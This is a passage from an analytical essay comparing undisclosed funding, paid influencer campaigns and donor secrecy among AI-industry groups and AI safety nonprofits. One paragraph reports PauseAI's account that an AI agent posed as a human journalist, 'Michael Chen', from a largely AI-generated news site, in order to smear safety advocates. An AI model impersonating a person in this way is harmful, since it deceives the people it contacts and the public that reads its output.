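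The group also appears in Dowdell's investigation, because some of the Urban Legend campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel publishes The Dossier, the newsletter that attacked the Future of Life Institute and Moskovitz's grants. He is a prominent critic of undisclosed influence, but he works for a group that keeps its own donors secret. His job there does not make his reporting wrong or prove that the group paid for the promotion.

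Sacks's accusation that "propaganda money" created Americans' distrust of AI could still be true, even if it is hypocritical. But Innovation Council Action could publish its donors' names, which would put its supporters in a better position to demand the same from ControlAI.

Tactics on the industry's side go beyond paying influencers. In February 2026, someone calling himself Michael Chen, of a news site called Acutus, emailed the campaign group PauseAI for comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen was an AI agent. It cites Model Republic's finding that AI had generated almost the whole site and that its ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. The link to OpenAI is tentative, and PauseAI, as the target, has reason to believe the worst.

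The evidence against Nvidia is weaker in another case. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces a network of pro-Nvidia accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed, but it does not establish who hired the operators. These accounts were more deceptive than any paid influencer, because invented people cannot hold sincere opinions.

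### Model Republic's own position

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston that campaigns against the conduct of AI companies. The Midas Project had campaigned against OpenAI before these investigations, and it was one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. It therefore has a side in the dispute, and its donors matter for the same reason that Nirit Weiss-Blatt's do. If its donors also fund AI safety campaigns, readers should know that one side is paying for investigations of the other.

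Dowdell published the data behind his work, so a reader who distrusts the Midas Project can follow the same links and check whether they pass through the same address. Johnston's analysis is harder to repeat because he found the accounts using AI tools and keywords he chose himself.

### The campaigns side by side

| | Build American AI's video offers | Urban Legend's AI campaigns | ControlAI's SciShow episode | Protect What's Human's main advertisements |
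|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Practice on individual videos unclear | None on most posts | "Partnered" in ControlAI's announcement | Recognisable as advertisements |
| Naming the payer | Brief reportedly kept the funding out of view | One post named Build American AI | Description directs viewers to ControlAI | The Future of Life Institute announced the campaign |
| Script | Sample scripts supplied | Campaign supplies the article to promote | Sponsor's role unknown | Institute controls every word |
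| Scale | Up to $5,000 a video | More than 80 influencers | 1.8 million views | Up to $8 million |
| Financial interest | Strong, through backers in AI companies | Strong for Nvidia if it paid, otherwise unclear | None shown, but main donors unnamed | Weak, since most of the money came from Vitalik Buterin |

The industry's campaigns look worse on labelling and naming the payer. A SciShow viewer could at least find ControlAI's name in the video description, whereas most of the Urban Legend posts gave no sign that an organisation was involved. The backers of the industry's campaigns also have a much clearer financial interest, because lighter regulation could raise the value of companies they own or run.

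The comparison favours the nonprofits less on control of content and disclosure of donors. The Future of Life Institute had full control over the content of its television advertisements, though they were clearly advertisements and not personal opinions. The public cannot trace the money behind either ControlAI or Build American AI to its original source. Huxiu says People First recruited people to make paid posts for Protect What's Human. If so, those posts would closely resemble Build American AI's campaign, including its preference for ordinary people over experts.

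If ControlAI paid about $40,000 for each of its 14 videos, it spent about $560,000, which would buy 112 videos at Build American AI's top rate of $5,000. Many short posts by people who never discuss politics may seem more like a spontaneous shift in public mood than one long video on a science channel does.

### The argument from matching

Supporters of AI safety outreach often defend it by pointing to the industry's money, and they are largely right about election spending. If $20 million was all that Anthropic gave, the Campaign Legal Center's total leaves more than $160 million from other donors. Public First Action's budgets are large, but much smaller than that. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one of its projects, a $15 million effort to win over conservatives.

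The argument is weaker for videos and journalism. The $42.6 million in the best-documented safety outreach cannot sensibly be compared with money for candidates. OpenAI's cash grants to newsrooms are about the same size as the Tarbell Center's income. A proper comparison would need the full budget of Build American AI's influencer campaign, which a list of Leading the Future's donors does not include.

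Each side can also make the argument against the other. Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, complained to the *New York Post* about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The newspaper supported him by citing a report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, said that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive.

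The numbers support that criticism. By the report's own count, only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, or $611 million, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. The $37.8 billion exactly matches *Transformer*'s estimate of what Anthropic's founders had pledged to charity early in 2026. If the figure comes from that estimate, it includes money the founders can still withdraw or give to an unrelated cause.

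More money has not clearly bought the industry what it wanted, either. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. Safety groups that already have public opinion moving their way need to match the industry's access to legislators more than its output of videos.

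The need to match Build American AI might justify a bigger budget, but it is no reason to copy the group's methods. A nonprofit that responded with its own unlabelled lifestyle videos would mislead more people.

### Whether a warning calls for more openness

Many people would hold a group that warns of a public danger to a higher standard than a company selling shoes. Someone who hears that AI may cause extinction cannot test the claim the way a shopper can try on shoes, and may change a vote or a career because of it. The listener has to rely on the speaker's honesty and judgement, so a hidden sponsor is more harmful.

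This argument also applies to Build American AI, whose scripts warn of a public danger from China that ordinary viewers would find almost as hard to check. The higher standard should therefore depend on the claim in a message, whichever side pays for it. A company's profit motive adds to the duty, but a charity has the full duty even when its intentions are good.

AI safety groups have another reason to be open, because they ask AI companies for transparency. *Transformer* calls it ironic that Public First Action, which has made AI company transparency a priority, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping the donors anonymous. The criticism is more credible because *Transformer*'s main funder worries about AI risk.

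The best objection to disclosure is that it can expose donors to abuse. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, by the Tech Oversight Project, reports that anonymous accounts tied to people connected with the super PAC have made personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates. The headline overstates that evidence, and the Tech Oversight Project is a critic of the industry. Still, a small donor might reasonably want to avoid such attacks. Someone who gives millions to change public policy has a weaker claim to privacy. The Tarbell Center's rule, which names everyone who gives more than $10,000, would identify large donors while letting small ones stay anonymous.
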